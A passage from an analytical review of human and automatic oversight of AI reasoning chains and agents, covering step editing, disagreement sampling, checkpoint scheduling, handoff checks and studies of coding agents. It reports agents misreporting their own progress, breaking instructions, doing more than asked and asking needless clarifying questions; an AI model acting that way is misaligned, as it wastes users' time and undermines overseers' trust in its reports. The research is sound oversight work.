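A later step that doesn't receive the original report can't detect that the pharmacist has mistyped "250 mg" as "2,500 mg". It may also lack information it needs, as happened in half of Manivannan's selective reruns. A developer could add a separate check that compares the edited value with the report and warns the pharmacist of a mismatch, while the chain continues from the value the pharmacist confirms.

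Comparing two numbers doesn't require a language model. Where a rule connects the steps to the answer, ordinary code can read the edited fields and apply the rule, which is more reliable than asking a model to copy the fields into a tool request. This works for totals, unit conversions, eligibility criteria and database queries. For Alex's feedback, no rule turns a list of suggestions into a friendly paragraph, so the software can instead delete everything that depended on the old list and have the model rewrite the paragraph from the new one.

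The software can also check whether a correction had its intended effect. If the pharmacist doubles the daily dose and the converted figure stays at 0.25 grams, the interface should flag the mismatch. An unchanged final answer is weaker evidence of a fault, because some corrections don't affect the conclusion. Before release, developers can correct runs that contained real errors and count how often the right answer follows. They should also rerun the same cases without the correction, since a second attempt sometimes succeeds anyway. Unreadable answers should be counted separately.

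## Choosing which cases and which moments to check

A pharmacist with 200 trial reports can't read every step of every run. Reading them all might not help anyway, because reviewing steps that are nearly always right can introduce more errors than it fixes. Someone has to decide which reports the pharmacist reviews and at which points a run pauses for a reply.

### Sampling five answers

One way to choose the cases is to run the model several times and look for disagreement. Cai, Chang and Han (2023), in *Human-in-the-Loop through Chain-of-Thought*, built their Manual Correction System on this idea. The software asks the model the same question five times, with enough randomness for the reasoning to vary, and measures how much the final answers differ. If p_a is the share of samples that gave answer a, the measure is the entropy of the answers:

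DE = −Σ p_a · ln(p_a)

When all five answers agree, that answer's share is 1 and the entropy is 0. When four agree and one differs, the entropy is −(0.8 · ln 0.8 + 0.2 · ln 0.2), or about 0.50 nats (the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural). A three-to-two split gives 0.67, and five different answers give the maximum, 1.61.

The software ranks the questions by entropy and sends the top 40% to a person. That person reads one of the model's reasoning traces and can change, add or delete a sentence. The model then answers again from the corrected trace. In one example, Clarence has 5 oranges, gets 3 more from Joyce and buys 9 Skittles. The model subtracts the 9 Skittles from the 8 oranges and reports −1 oranges. Deleting the sentence with that subtraction leaves the right answer, 8.

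The 40% is a budget for human time, so the level of disagreement that triggers a review varies between datasets. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, the five answers differed on 81% of questions, and about half of those went unreviewed. On SingleEq, a set of easier problems, they differed on only 27%, so the reviewer also had to read some questions where all five answers agreed.

Cai and colleagues compared final answers, but software could also compare the outputs of a single step. If three of five extractions return "250 mg" and two return "250 mg twice daily", the pharmacist knows to check that extraction. Comparing only the final answers can miss such a disagreement. For example, readings of 250 mg and 300 mg twice daily lead to the same verdict, although at least one is wrong.

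### How much the corrections added

All the results come from text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3.

| Method | GSM8K | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, no help | 56.48% | 68.00% |
| Self-consistency (most common of five answers) | 58.85% | 75.70% |
| Human correction | 61.56% | 74.60% |
| Both | 62.92% | 80.10% |

On SVAMP, another set of arithmetic word problems, voting (taking the model's most common answer across samples) worked better than human correction and needed no human time. The two methods work best together because they tend to fix different errors. According to Cai and colleagues, voting helps when the model misreads the question in some samples, but does little for calculation errors. People corrected calculations, added missing steps such as unit conversions, and removed irrelevant steps.

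The system already needs the five samples to measure disagreement, so the vote requires no extra sampling. The fairest measure of people's contribution is therefore the gain from adding their corrections to the vote, which was about 4 points on both datasets. On the 1,319 GSM8K problems, about 528 reviews produced roughly 54 more right answers. Each review took 45 seconds on average, so each additional right answer took about seven minutes of review.

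Ranking the questions by disagreement saved work. When people checked every GSM8K trace, without voting, accuracy reached 63.76%. Checking only the 40% of questions with the most disagreement achieved about 70% of the gain from checking them all.

Even checking everything left more than a third of the answers wrong, because small edits couldn't repair most of the faulty traces. In Cai and colleagues' analysis of GSM8K errors, such edits couldn't fix 478 of 568, for example because the model had misunderstood the question or chosen the wrong formula. Their counts for nine of the twelve datasets contradict their claim that correcting single sentences solves the majority of faulty traces. Some of the counts are also unreliable, such as the 92 errors listed for a dataset where the reported accuracy implies 42.

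The paper doesn't identify the people who made the corrections or say whether they could see the right answers. Someone with the answers would notice nearly every error and rarely spoil a correct trace, so the results might be an upper limit on what ordinary users could achieve. Human correction didn't lower accuracy on any of the twelve datasets, though the easier ones would probably have shown a loss if reviewers had spoiled correct traces at the 11% rate estimated earlier for plans. The reviewers may have had the answers, or the problems may just have been easy to check.

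### Errors on which every sample agrees

Reviewing disagreements works only if wrong answers vary between samples. The table divides each dataset into questions where all five samples agreed and questions where they split. The accuracy figures are for a single answer, and the last column is calculated from the published results.

| Dataset | Questions with full agreement | Accuracy with full agreement | Accuracy when split | Share of all errors with full agreement |
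|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19% | 93% | 48% | 3% |
| SingleEq | 73% | 98% | 51% | 11% |
| CommonsenseQA | 65% | 86% | 47% | 33% |
| StrategyQA | 66% | 66% | 49% | 56% |

On GSM8K, almost every error came with some disagreement. On StrategyQA, whose questions have yes-or-no answers, more than half of the errors came with none, so a person who reviewed only the cases with disagreement would miss them.

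The choice of cases can determine whether review raises or lowers accuracy. The hypothetical reviewer in the opening section corrects a little over a third of wrong steps and spoils 5% of right ones. By the formula given there, review raises accuracy only when more than 11.5% of the items are wrong. In the GSM8K results, 52% of the split answers and 7% of the unanimous ones were wrong, so the same reviewer would raise accuracy by about 18 points on the split answers and lower it by about 2 points on the unanimous ones. The real gain would probably be smaller, because questions that divide the model also tend to be harder for people to correct it on.

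Agreement can be a poor guide with stronger models too. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that students had collected from three sizes of GPT-4.1, with 50 samples per question. On GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions, the largest model gave the same answer in at least 80% of samples on 77% of the cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. Higher agreement was associated with higher accuracy, but the correlations were weak to moderate (between 0.20 and 0.59), and on GPQA the largest model had the lowest correlation.

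In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors that a model repeated in all 15 extra samples. Entropy distinguished these errors from right answers roughly as well as guessing, as expected, since the researchers had selected the errors for their consistency. As models in the Qwen and Llama families grew, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, while the repeated ones stayed about as common or increased slightly. The errors that remain in a larger model are therefore more likely to escape an entropy filter.

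Reasoning seems to have a similar effect. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off, leaving the models otherwise unchanged. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match in all ten comparisons. For the 8B model on one set of mathematics problems, the chance of a match rose from 38% to 51%. Reasoning also made the models more accurate. On average, the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14%. A reviewer would have fewer errors to find, but disagreement between samples would probably be a weaker clue to each one.

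A second model can reveal some of the errors that the first one repeats. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated a wrong answer. In *COMED* (2026), the second model rarely disagreed strongly, but when it did, the first model's answer was confident and wrong about two-thirds of the time. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measures how improbable the first model's words are according to the second. On every benchmark, this or a related measure predicted errors better than asking the second model whether the answer was true.

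Two models can still share a misconception. In a small additional test, Ding found that smaller GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than expected by chance. The test used four-option questions, which leave little room for mistakes to differ, whereas Tan and colleagues used open questions. So a second model from another company is a useful filter, but its errors aren't independent of the first model's.

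Disagreement can also arise when nothing is wrong. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 models with people who had sorted texts into categories. In the studies where the human labels were more reliable, models agreed with a person about 89% of the time on clear texts and 66% on ambiguous ones. The models mostly differed from people on texts that people also disagreed about. Someone reviewing such a case has to make a choice, and may find no error to correct. If the pharmacist's limit applies to adults and the report covers patients aged 16 to 20, sampling more answers won't settle which limit to use.

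### What the checking cost

Cai and colleagues also worked out the cost of their system on SingleEq. The table gives averages per problem.

| Method | Time | Cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person solves the problem | 60 s | $0.125 | 93.20% |
| Model, one answer | 0.8 s | $0.080 | 85.04% |
| Self-consistency, ten answers | 8 s | $0.800 | 92.49% |
| Human correction and self-consistency | 16.8 s | $0.505 | 94.09% |

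A person working alone cost a quarter as much as the combined system and was less accurate by under one percentage point, or four or five of the dataset's 508 problems. Cai and colleagues describe the combined system's cost as acceptable and point to its higher user satisfaction score, but they don't discuss how much less a person alone cost.

The arithmetic behind the $0.505 is

6 × $0.08 + 40% × $0.0625 = $0.48 + $0.025

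The first part of the cost covers six model calls, five to sample answers and one to answer again after the correction. The second covers a person paid $7.50 an hour to spend 30 seconds on each reviewed problem. Model calls make up 95% of the total. Only the reviewed 40% of problems need the sixth call, but the calculation includes it for all of them. Correcting this mistake lowers the cost by less than five cents.

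A person working alone needs 60 seconds per problem. The combined system needs an average of 12 seconds of a person's time, because it sends only 40% of the problems for review, but it also uses $0.48 in model calls. Saving 48 seconds is worth that price if a person's time costs at least $36 an hour. If each call cost a tenth as much, the break-even wage would be $3.60 an hour. Because the result depends on prices, the table can't show whether such a system would be worth building with another model or with reviewers paid a pharmacist's salary.

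The economic model that accompanies the table doesn't help much with this decision. From users' satisfaction ratings, Cai and colleagues estimated that utility is proportional to x^2.05 · y^1.94, where x is the amount of model use and y the amount of human work. Under this formula, the best plan spends 2.05/(2.05 + 1.94), or 51%, of the budget on the model, but their own system spends 95%. The formula also gives zero utility to any plan that uses only a person or only a model, although both kinds score above 80 out of 100 in their table.

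### A model of when to stop a run

Once a run has started, the decision is when to interrupt it. Checking after every step catches errors early but takes time even when nothing is wrong. Checking only at the end is quick when the run succeeds, but an early error may force the agent to redo almost everything.

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, first watched eight people supervise agents on five tasks, such as booking a trip or turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven disliked checking only at the end. One said of checking every step, "I'd rather do it myself". Most people went through the same cycle:

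1. Confirmation: they looked at the result to see whether it was right.
2. Diagnosis: if it wasn't, they went back through the steps from the beginning to find the first mistake.
3. Correction: they told the agent how to fix it.
4. Redo: the agent repeated that step and the ones after it.

The researchers turned this cycle into a formula for the expected time. Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step i, and the next check comes after step j. The expected time from there to the end of the task is

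T[i, j] = t_confirm(j) + P(no error by j) · min_k T[j, k] + Σ_m P(first error at m) · (D + t_correct(m) + R + min_k T[m − 1, k])

where m runs over the steps from i + 1 to j. The terms are as follows.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| t_confirm(j) | Time the user takes to confirm the result after step j |
| P(no error by j) | Chance that the agent gets every step from i + 1 to j right |
| P(first error at m) | Chance that the steps before m are right and step m is wrong |
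| D | Time to inspect steps i + 1 to m, one at a time |
| t_correct(m) | Time to explain the correction |
| R | Time for the agent to redo steps m to j |
| min_k T[j, k] | Expected time from step j on, if the next check (after step k) comes at the best point |
| min_k T[m − 1, k] | The same, starting from the last correct step before the error |

If every step succeeds with probability p, the chance of no error is p^(j − i), and the chance that the first error comes at step m is p^(m − i − 1) · (1 − p). The formula leaves out the time for the agent's first pass through the steps because it is the same under every schedule. The software finds the best place for each check by working backwards from the last step, where the remaining time is zero once the user has confirmed it.

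### Checking a twelve-step task

Consider a task with 12 steps, each 91% reliable, where a confirmation takes 10 seconds, inspecting one step takes 3 seconds and redoing one step takes 10 seconds. These values come from Zhou and colleagues' image-editing examples. Each step fails about 0.1 times on average before it succeeds, whatever the schedule, so the comparison can leave out the time spent explaining corrections.

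With a check after every step, an error never affects more than one step. The expected time for each step satisfies

T = 10 + 0.09 · (3 + 10 + T)

because 9% of the time the user has to inspect the step, the agent has to redo it and the user has to check it again. Solving for T gives 12.3 seconds, or 147 seconds for all 12 steps. Applying the full formula to the other two schedules gives the rest of the table.

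| Check | Confirming | Diagnosing | Redoing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the end only | 22 s | 17 s | 77 s | 116 s |
| After every fourth step | 42 s | 8 s | 30 s | 80 s |
| After every step | 132 s | 4 s | 12 s | 147 s |

Checking after every fourth step is fastest. It adds 20 seconds of confirmation compared with a single check at the end, but saves 47 seconds of repeated work. Including the agent's 120-second first pass, the totals are 236, 200 and 267 seconds, so checking every fourth step takes about 15% less time than a single final check.

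The best schedule depends heavily on the agent's reliability. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the same calculation gives 21 seconds for a single check at the end and 35 seconds for a check after every fourth step. In Zhou and colleagues' simulations of a 16-step task, the best schedule had checks at nearly every step when reliability was 70% or lower and only at the end when it was 99%. When four steps in the middle were less reliable than the rest, the checks clustered around them. The researchers based their success rates on older agents that completed roughly 30% to 60% of benchmark tasks, so the best schedule for a more reliable agent would have fewer checks under the same model.

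The formula accepts a different reliability for each step, so disagreement between samples could help set those values. Software could treat a step as less reliable when five samples of it disagree, and place a check after it. Neither group of researchers tested this combination.

### Time saved, and errors nobody counted

Zhou and colleagues tested their schedules with 48 people from a university community. Participants supervised simulated agents that filled a shopping cart, edited images or played the cooking game Overcooked. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with a single check at the end and once with checks where the model placed them. The researchers planted errors based on failures of real agents, and each participant also did one run without an error.

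Checks during the run reduced the average time from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds (13.54%). The saving was 17% for shopping, 16% for Overcooked and 7% for image editing. It also depended on where the error was. Runs with an early error finished about 29% faster, those with a middle error about 2% faster, and those with a late error 4.5% slower, because the earlier checks had found nothing. In a survey afterwards, 39 of the 48 participants (81%) preferred checks during the run and seven preferred one check at the end.

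Ordinary use would probably save less time than the experiment did. Both runs in each comparison contained an error, but at the reliabilities the researchers assumed, about a third of runs would contain none, and extra checks would only add time to those. Much of the saving also follows from the simulation's settings. The agent's work made up 78% of the total time, and the researchers had fixed how long each step took, so repeating fewer steps was bound to save time. The experiment still provides evidence on the human part of the cycle, as each confirmation took 38% less time with checks during the run because people had fewer steps to consider at once.

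The study measured task completion time and participants' preferences. It didn't report how many errors participants missed or how many correct steps they marked as wrong. In the survey, 81% agreed that checks during the run reduced errors, but that is only their impression. The formula gives the time to a correct result only if the user notices every error at the next check and then finds the first faulty step.

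Real users often miss errors. In five of the 40 runs in the researchers' preliminary study, participants failed to identify an error. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' test described earlier, people caught only about half of an agent's wrong answers. Missing an error is especially harmful under this model because the model treats everything before a confirmed point as correct and directs the user's search to later steps. Adding checks gives people more chances to notice an error, but also more chances to approve it and stop looking. A study would have to count the errors left in the final results to find out which effect is larger.

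The study's participants did not compare these schedules with a check after every step. Zhou and colleagues only simulated that option, again assuming that users notice every error. They also simulated checks at random points, and their schedule was slightly faster than the best random one. The number of checks seems to matter more than their exact position, at least when all the steps are equally reliable.

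A run may be worth interrupting even when doing so saves no time. The formula gives the same weight to a wrong image filter and a wrong bank transfer if they take equally long to redo. Zhou and colleagues suggest compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's estimated reliability. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) similarly argues for checks before consequential changes that are hard to reverse, when uncertainty is high, and when an action affects other people. In the pharmacist's case, that means stopping before the agent enters the result in a patient's record, even if every earlier step has been highly reliable.

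*Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that frequent or rushed requests for approval can make people review less carefully. Each check added as a precaution could therefore lower the chance, in the earlier formula, that the person notices an error at the other checks. Zhou and colleagues' model has no term for this effect.

### Automatic checks at each handoff

Software can check every step without tiring anyone. In Singh and Pawar's financial pipeline, a program compared each step's figures with reference values before the next agent received them. With these checks, 16.2% of planted errors survived, compared with 60.7% with no check and 58.4% with a single final check, which could flag errors but not correct them. Of the 140 reports, 96 contained none of the planted errors when each handoff was checked, compared with 28 when there was only a final check.

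The check after the first step caught about 261 of the 346 errors, and the other two checks together caught only five that it had missed. The later checks would have more errors to catch in a pipeline where later agents also made mistakes.

Singh and Pawar's third check caught roughly four in ten of the planted errors that reached it. The earlier checks had already removed most of the errors, leaving 24.6% in the text, and the third check flagged 10.7% of the original total. Singh and Pawar conclude that nearly 90% had become impossible to recover by then, which is unconvincing because that figure includes the errors already removed. A fair test of late detection would run the third check without the first two.

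Singh and Pawar also multiply the three checks' miss rates to predict how many errors will survive:

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 10.6%

This assumes that each check misses errors independently of the others. But 23.1% of the errors passed all three checks, more than twice the prediction, because the checks tended to miss the same ones. Fewer reached the final reports, since agents sometimes dropped a wrong figure for other reasons, as they did with about 39% of errors when there were no checks. Similarly, three human reviewers who look at the same screen and know the same things may provide much less protection than their separate detection rates suggest.

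Catching an error also didn't guarantee a correct report. In 87 of the 266 caught cases, the wrong figure disappeared but the next agent didn't pass on the correction, leaving a gap where the number should have been. There was only one false alarm in 266 cases, as one would expect from a program that had the right values. Singh and Pawar propose giving the next agent the correct value directly instead of attaching a note about it, which would remove some of the reasons models ignore corrections.

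The gaps also seem to explain why the reports' quality score was lower with checks at each handoff (3.93 out of 5) than with the final check (4.44). The score measured only whether a report was internally consistent, so a fluent report built on a false figure could score higher than an accurate one with a number missing. A developer who judged the handoff checks by that score would have removed them.

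Lost corrections also matter for the timing of human checks. In Zhou and colleagues' formula, a step has the same chance of success after a correction as before it. If the next agent loses a third of the corrections, the step after a correction is one of the riskiest in the run, and a schedule based on the agent's usual reliability could leave it unchecked.

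## What automatic correction leaves for people to fix

Singh and Pawar's handoff checks removed most of the planted errors without human help. If a study compares human editing only with an uncorrected run, the measured benefit can therefore include repairs that software would have made. In Cai and colleagues' study, for example, reviewers added less to a vote among five samples than to a single answer. Studies should compare human editing with the best automatic correction available as well as with no correction.

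Automatic correction works only if there is something to check against. Some errors are checkable, meaning they conflict with a fact, a rule or a calculation. The missing "twice daily" is checkable because the trial report gives the frequency. Others are errors of intent, which depend on what the user wants, knows or would accept. Suppose the pharmacist has in mind a patient with failing kidneys, who shouldn't exceed 0.2 grams a day. If the chain's input doesn't mention this patient, every step can match the report and the product label, and the answer may still be wrong for them.

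A program can check for an error of intent once the user states the requirement. If the pharmacist writes the lower limit into the instructions, the program can test whether the chain used it.

### Agents that fix their own mistakes

The simplest automatic correction is to let the agent keep working. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,259 recorded runs of agents that operate websites and desktop programs, and identified 1,403 errors. Two models proposed the error labels, and three researchers checked them all. In one run, an agent looking for a flight typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It noticed the mistake one step later and reopened the airline's site three steps after that. An error counted as recovered if the record showed that the agent had resolved it without help.

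| Model | Tasks | Errors | Recovered | Unresolved errors per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Computer use | 588 | 46% | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Computer use | 343 | 66% | 0.35 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Computer use | 271 | 61% | 0.31 |
| GPT-5 | Web | 201 | 33% | 0.49 |

The last column, calculated from the published counts, includes runs without errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made about half as many errors per run as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and recovered from a larger share of them. The lower recovery rate on web tasks is hard to interpret because those runs used different agent software and their records lacked screenshots, so some recoveries may have been missed.

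An agent's ability to fix its own errors can change whether human review helps. If 20% of steps are wrong and the agent fixes 66% of those errors itself, 6.8% of steps are still wrong. That is below the 11.5% break-even point for the hypothetical reviewer in the opening section, so reviewing the steps after the agent's repairs would do harm, even though reviewing them beforehand would have helped.

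Interrupting an agent as soon as it makes an error would often waste effort. On the computer-use tasks, agents recovered from 55% of errors. Half of the recoveries whose length the researchers could measure took two steps or fewer, though the longest took 78. Duan and colleagues didn't interrupt any agents, so they inferred the drawbacks of early interruption rather than measuring them. Waiting also has a drawback if the agent can't undo its mistake.

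They also built a predictor, ReCoF, to decide which errors the agent needs help with. Of 63 test errors by Claude Sonnet 4.5, 23 remained unresolved. On average, ReCoF flagged about 15 of these, along with about six that the agent went on to fix. The researchers used their own labels to show ReCoF where each error occurred, but a working system would first have to detect the error.

Agents often failed tasks even after recovering from errors. They completed 60% of tasks when they recovered from every identified error, 18% when they recovered from some, and 21% when they recovered from none.

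### Checking equations as the model writes

Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026), in *Catch It Where It Happens*, correct mathematical reasoning before the model has finished it. Their software works in four steps:

1. It picks out each equation as the model completes it, skipping definitions and equations to be solved, such as x² + 2x + 1 = 0.
2. A computer algebra program calculates both sides. If the equation contains variables, the program tries sample values.
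3. If the two sides differ, the software stops the model and deletes everything after the faulty line.
4. It adds a sentence, worded as if the model had written it, that gives the two conflicting values and proposes redoing the step. The model then continues.

The software makes at most three corrections per problem. It leaves the faulty line in view, which Sahnan and colleagues argued should be harmful. Elimelech and colleagues didn't test a version that deletes the line, so their experiment can't show whether leaving it in view does harm.

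They tested three models on 2,700 symbolic mathematics problems, with five attempts at each problem both with and without the checks.

| Model | Right without checks | Right with checks | Answers corrected at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 23.4% | 24.8% | 21.8% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 45.2% | 48.2% | 41.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 62.4% | 68.0% | 53.1% |

Each check took only about 25 milliseconds of CPU time, and the models wrote only 6–7% more text. Accuracy rose by 6 to 10 points among answers with a detected error and hardly changed among the rest. Some of that gain may come from the extra reasoning, because the experiment had no comparison in which the model redid a line without being told of an error in it.

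For Qwen3-30B, about four-fifths of the gain came from problems that it solved on only some attempts, so the checks helped mostly with slips on problems within the model's ability.

The checker would have flagged over half of the Qwen3-30B answers, but only 38% were wrong, so more than a quarter of the flagged answers were right without any correction. The model may have recovered by itself in some of these cases. In others, the checker may have been mistaken, because it tests each equation without the problem's assumptions and can reject one that holds only for positive numbers.

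The method also misses any error that doesn't produce a false equation, such as a misread problem, a wrong premise or a bad strategy. In the dose chain, "250 mg = 0.25 g" would pass, although the daily dose is 0.5 grams. Catching that error requires checking the dose against the report.

### Correcting agents at work

*Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that covers a wider range of errors by using a model as the checker. This observer reads a coding agent's run at regular intervals, looks for departures from the user's instructions, repetitive loops and failed tool calls, and adds guidance that the user doesn't see. In one case, a developer asked for a thorough review with a particular tool, but the agent started reading the code directly instead. The observer flagged this, and the agent switched to the tool.

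Another model classified the agent as having recovered in 91% of 5,194 runs with a single intervention from Wink. Agents often recover without help, so this figure doesn't show how many recoveries Wink's guidance caused. A 15-day trial in which Nanda and colleagues switched Wink on for half of the traffic gives better evidence. Engineers intervened significantly less often per session in that half. Wink therefore took over some of the correcting that people had been doing, including reminders of instructions they had already given.

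### What developers do before, during and after a run

A person still has to provide the instructions that such a system enforces. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* reports interviews with 17 developers in July and August 2025. The researchers and 12 of the developers worked at Microsoft. Some developers set limits before giving an agent a task. One kept a list of things the agent must not delete, and another maintained a file of instructions about the codebase. Others relied on the default settings.

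Next, they planned the work with the agent, divided it into small pieces, and sometimes wrote the most important lines of code themselves. They found it hard to know how much to spell out. One developer gave the example of a journey from X to Y with a stop at T. An agent may program exactly that route, when the code should also let the user set the length of the stop. An automatic check against the request wouldn't find this omission, because the request didn't mention the length of the stop.

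Developers rarely watched the agent work, probably because most tasks were small and finished quickly. When they spotted a problem during a run, new instructions often failed to fix it. One said that the agent "doesn't get back on track" after being redirected, so they stopped it, changed the prompt and started again.

Most of the checking they described came afterwards. One developer read every line of code meant for a larger system, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes. After each fix, developers felt they had to review all the code again in case the agent had changed something else. To save time, many treated a sensible plan as evidence that the agent had followed it, or passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Some trusted the agent when the code used a library they didn't know, even though they were least able to notice a mistake then.

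These were experienced developers at well-resourced companies who mostly delegated small tasks. People who supervise longer runs may need to watch more closely.

### What people correct in practice

For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected logs of almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to share them. In sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users interrupted 4.5% of turns and objected to the result after about 46%. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

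Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports similar interruption rates, about 5% of turns for new users and 9% for experienced ones. Experienced users were also more likely to let the agent act without approving each step, so they seem to have replaced routine approval with occasional intervention. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to provide missing technical context or a correction. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, while Baumann and colleagues found the opposite. The results may differ because the studies had different users or counted questions differently.

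*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined what people objected to. The researchers used GPT-5.4 to find 16,118 episodes in 20,574 sessions, some of which came from an earlier release of SWE-chat. The table shows the six most common problems. An episode could involve more than one problem, and the last column is an interpretation, not a result of the study.

| Problem | Share of episodes | What an automatic check would need |
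|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38% | The instruction |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27% | Often, information only the developer has |
| Misreported its own progress | 23% | The actual state of the work |
| Wrote faulty code | 18% | A test that covers the fault |
| Misdiagnosed a technical problem | 12% | Evidence from the project |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10% | The limits of the request |

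Many of these corrections repeated something the developer had already said or that was already clear from the project. An unclear or incomplete request contributed to only 15% of episodes, though the true share could be higher because the model judging the episodes couldn't determine the cause in another 27%. In one unclear request, a developer asked for pagination, meaning numbered pages, and the agent built a page that kept loading as the user scrolled.

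Tang and colleagues also report that 91% of the visible fixes came after the developer objected. The study counted an episode only if the developer had objected or corrected the agent, so it left out errors that the agent fixed before anybody complained. The 91% figure therefore doesn't mean that agents rarely correct themselves.

### Needless questions

An agent can avoid some errors of intent by asking the user, but questions take up the user's time. Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, studied agents that ask when the answer is already available to them. For example, a user asks the agent to send the draft addressed to Sam, and the agent asks which draft the user means, even though the workspace contains exactly one draft addressed to Sam.

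Four of the paper's five models asked needless questions on 82–93% of unambiguous requests, the range the paper gives for its models. The fifth, Phi-4, did so on only about 36%. These rates don't describe agents in general, because the models were small (2 to 14 billion parameters) and each request involved only three items. The researchers also chose models that sometimes asked needlessly and sometimes acted, and excluded several that almost always or almost never asked.

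A fixed rule supervised these agents instead of a person. It had access to the right item, decided when to intervene, and supplied the correction. People who judged the same cases without seeing the rule's decisions mostly agreed with them, so the rule was a reasonable way to identify needless questions. The experiment can't show how real users would react to the questions or how many they would tolerate.

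In four of the models, internal values indicated that the request was clear even when the model asked about it, so confusion was often not the cause. Whenever Qwen2.5-3B was about to ask about a request it represented as clear, the researchers adjusted a value linked to asking. Failures in 200 test cases fell from 86–95 to 16–24, while the number of useful questions hardly changed. Telling the model in the prompt not to ask unnecessary questions led to more interventions.

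### Would better models make step editing unnecessary?

There is good evidence that people need to correct better models less often. Claude Sonnet 4.5 left about a third as many unresolved errors per run as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic's staff intervened 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. In Tang and colleagues' data, the number of problems per user turn fell between February 2025 and April 2026, and faulty code made up a smaller share of them. When errors are rarer, editing every step is also more likely to do more harm than good.

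However, newer models aren't better in every respect. When Nanda and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.5 with Sonnet 4.5, the share of runs in which the agent failed to follow instructions fell from 18.7% to 13.2%, but repetitive loops rose from 2.2% to 3.6% and tool failures stayed at about 11%. People may also give better models harder work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) estimates that the value of the average session rose by 27% between October 2025 and April 2026.

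Better reasoning can't always make up for missing context. A better model may search more records or notice that it needs to ask about kidney function. But if only the pharmacist knows about the patient and nobody asks, the model can't work out the lower limit from the trial report.

Unstated preferences also limit accuracy. Suppose developers all ask for pagination in the same words, but 70% want numbered pages and 30% want continuous scrolling. A model with no other information can satisfy at most 70% of them, however capable it is. To do better, it needs evidence of what each developer wants, such as an answer to a question, a stored preference or similar pages elsewhere in the project.

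Anthropic estimates that across about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, users made 70% of the planning decisions, about what to do, and 20% of the execution decisions, about how to do it. Sessions that ran into trouble ended in verified success 15% of the time for users rated as experts in the task and 4% of the time for novices. Claude rated expertise from the same transcripts, partly by whether users corrected it, so some users may have been rated as experts because their sessions went well.

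None of this requires people to edit steps, because they can also state their wishes in advance or answer questions. In the spreadsheet study by Kumar and colleagues, users gave far more requirements when asked questions than when shown a proposed plan. But questions help only if they cover the right things, and users may not think to mention something until they see the agent's assumptions. A pharmacist who sees "Limit used: 0.4 grams a day, healthy adult" has a reason to mention the patient's kidneys, even if the agent never asked about them.

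## Evidence from fields where errors are costly

The pharmacist's mistakes could harm a patient, but most people in the experiments so far were students, crowd workers or software developers doing low-risk tasks. A direct test of step editing in professional work would need tasks with known answers and two groups of professionals who could read the same steps, with only one group able to edit them. None of the studies described below made that comparison.

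How useful these studies still are depends on what their participants could do. If participants could change an intermediate output, such as a database query, a study can show how often they ended up with the right answer. If they could only read the steps, it shows only whether visible reasoning helped them judge the answer. If they saw only a finished answer, it shows how well people check finished work.

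### Database queries

Database work comes closest to a direct test. A model writes an SQL query from the user's question, and the database runs it to get the answer, so the query is an intermediate output. A person can edit it before seeing the result, as with the code in Stepwise and Phasewise.

In Tian and colleagues' user study of STEPS, the system with editable explanations, participants answered an average of 5.7 out of eight questions correctly in ten minutes. About one in seven of the queries they finished was still wrong. All 24 participants came from a university, and only four could write SQL fluently. Participants could see the SQL but not edit it, so the study didn't compare STEPS with the simplest alternative, editing the SQL directly.

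The follow-up, *SQLucid*, reports that users raised accuracy from 48% to 85%. But the 48% is the share of all assigned questions that the model's first query got right, while the 85% covers only the questions people finished. People answered about 70% of all assigned questions correctly. The same calculation gives about 43% for DIY, the tool with menus, and 20% for MISP, which uses multiple-choice questions. Both are below the accuracy of the model's first attempts, which was 48% and 51% respectively. People using those two tools often ran out of time, which accounts for part of SQLucid's lead.

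Researchers have since used similar explanations to prepare training data. In *Text-to-SQL Domain Adaptation via Human-LLM Collaborative Data Annotation* (2025), a model compares a query's explained steps with the question the query should answer, which helps annotators find mismatches.

*Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (2024) compares repair tools with direct editing. Its 26 participants, again from a university, repaired queries that earlier models had got wrong. The software randomly assigned a repair tool to each query.

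| Repair tool | Queries repaired correctly | Mean time for a correct repair |
|---|---|---|
| Editing the SQL directly | 55% | 110 s |
| Step-by-step explanation with menus (DIY) | 56% | 111 s |
| Diagram of the query | 60% | 116 s |
| Dialogue (MISP) | 53% | 129 s |

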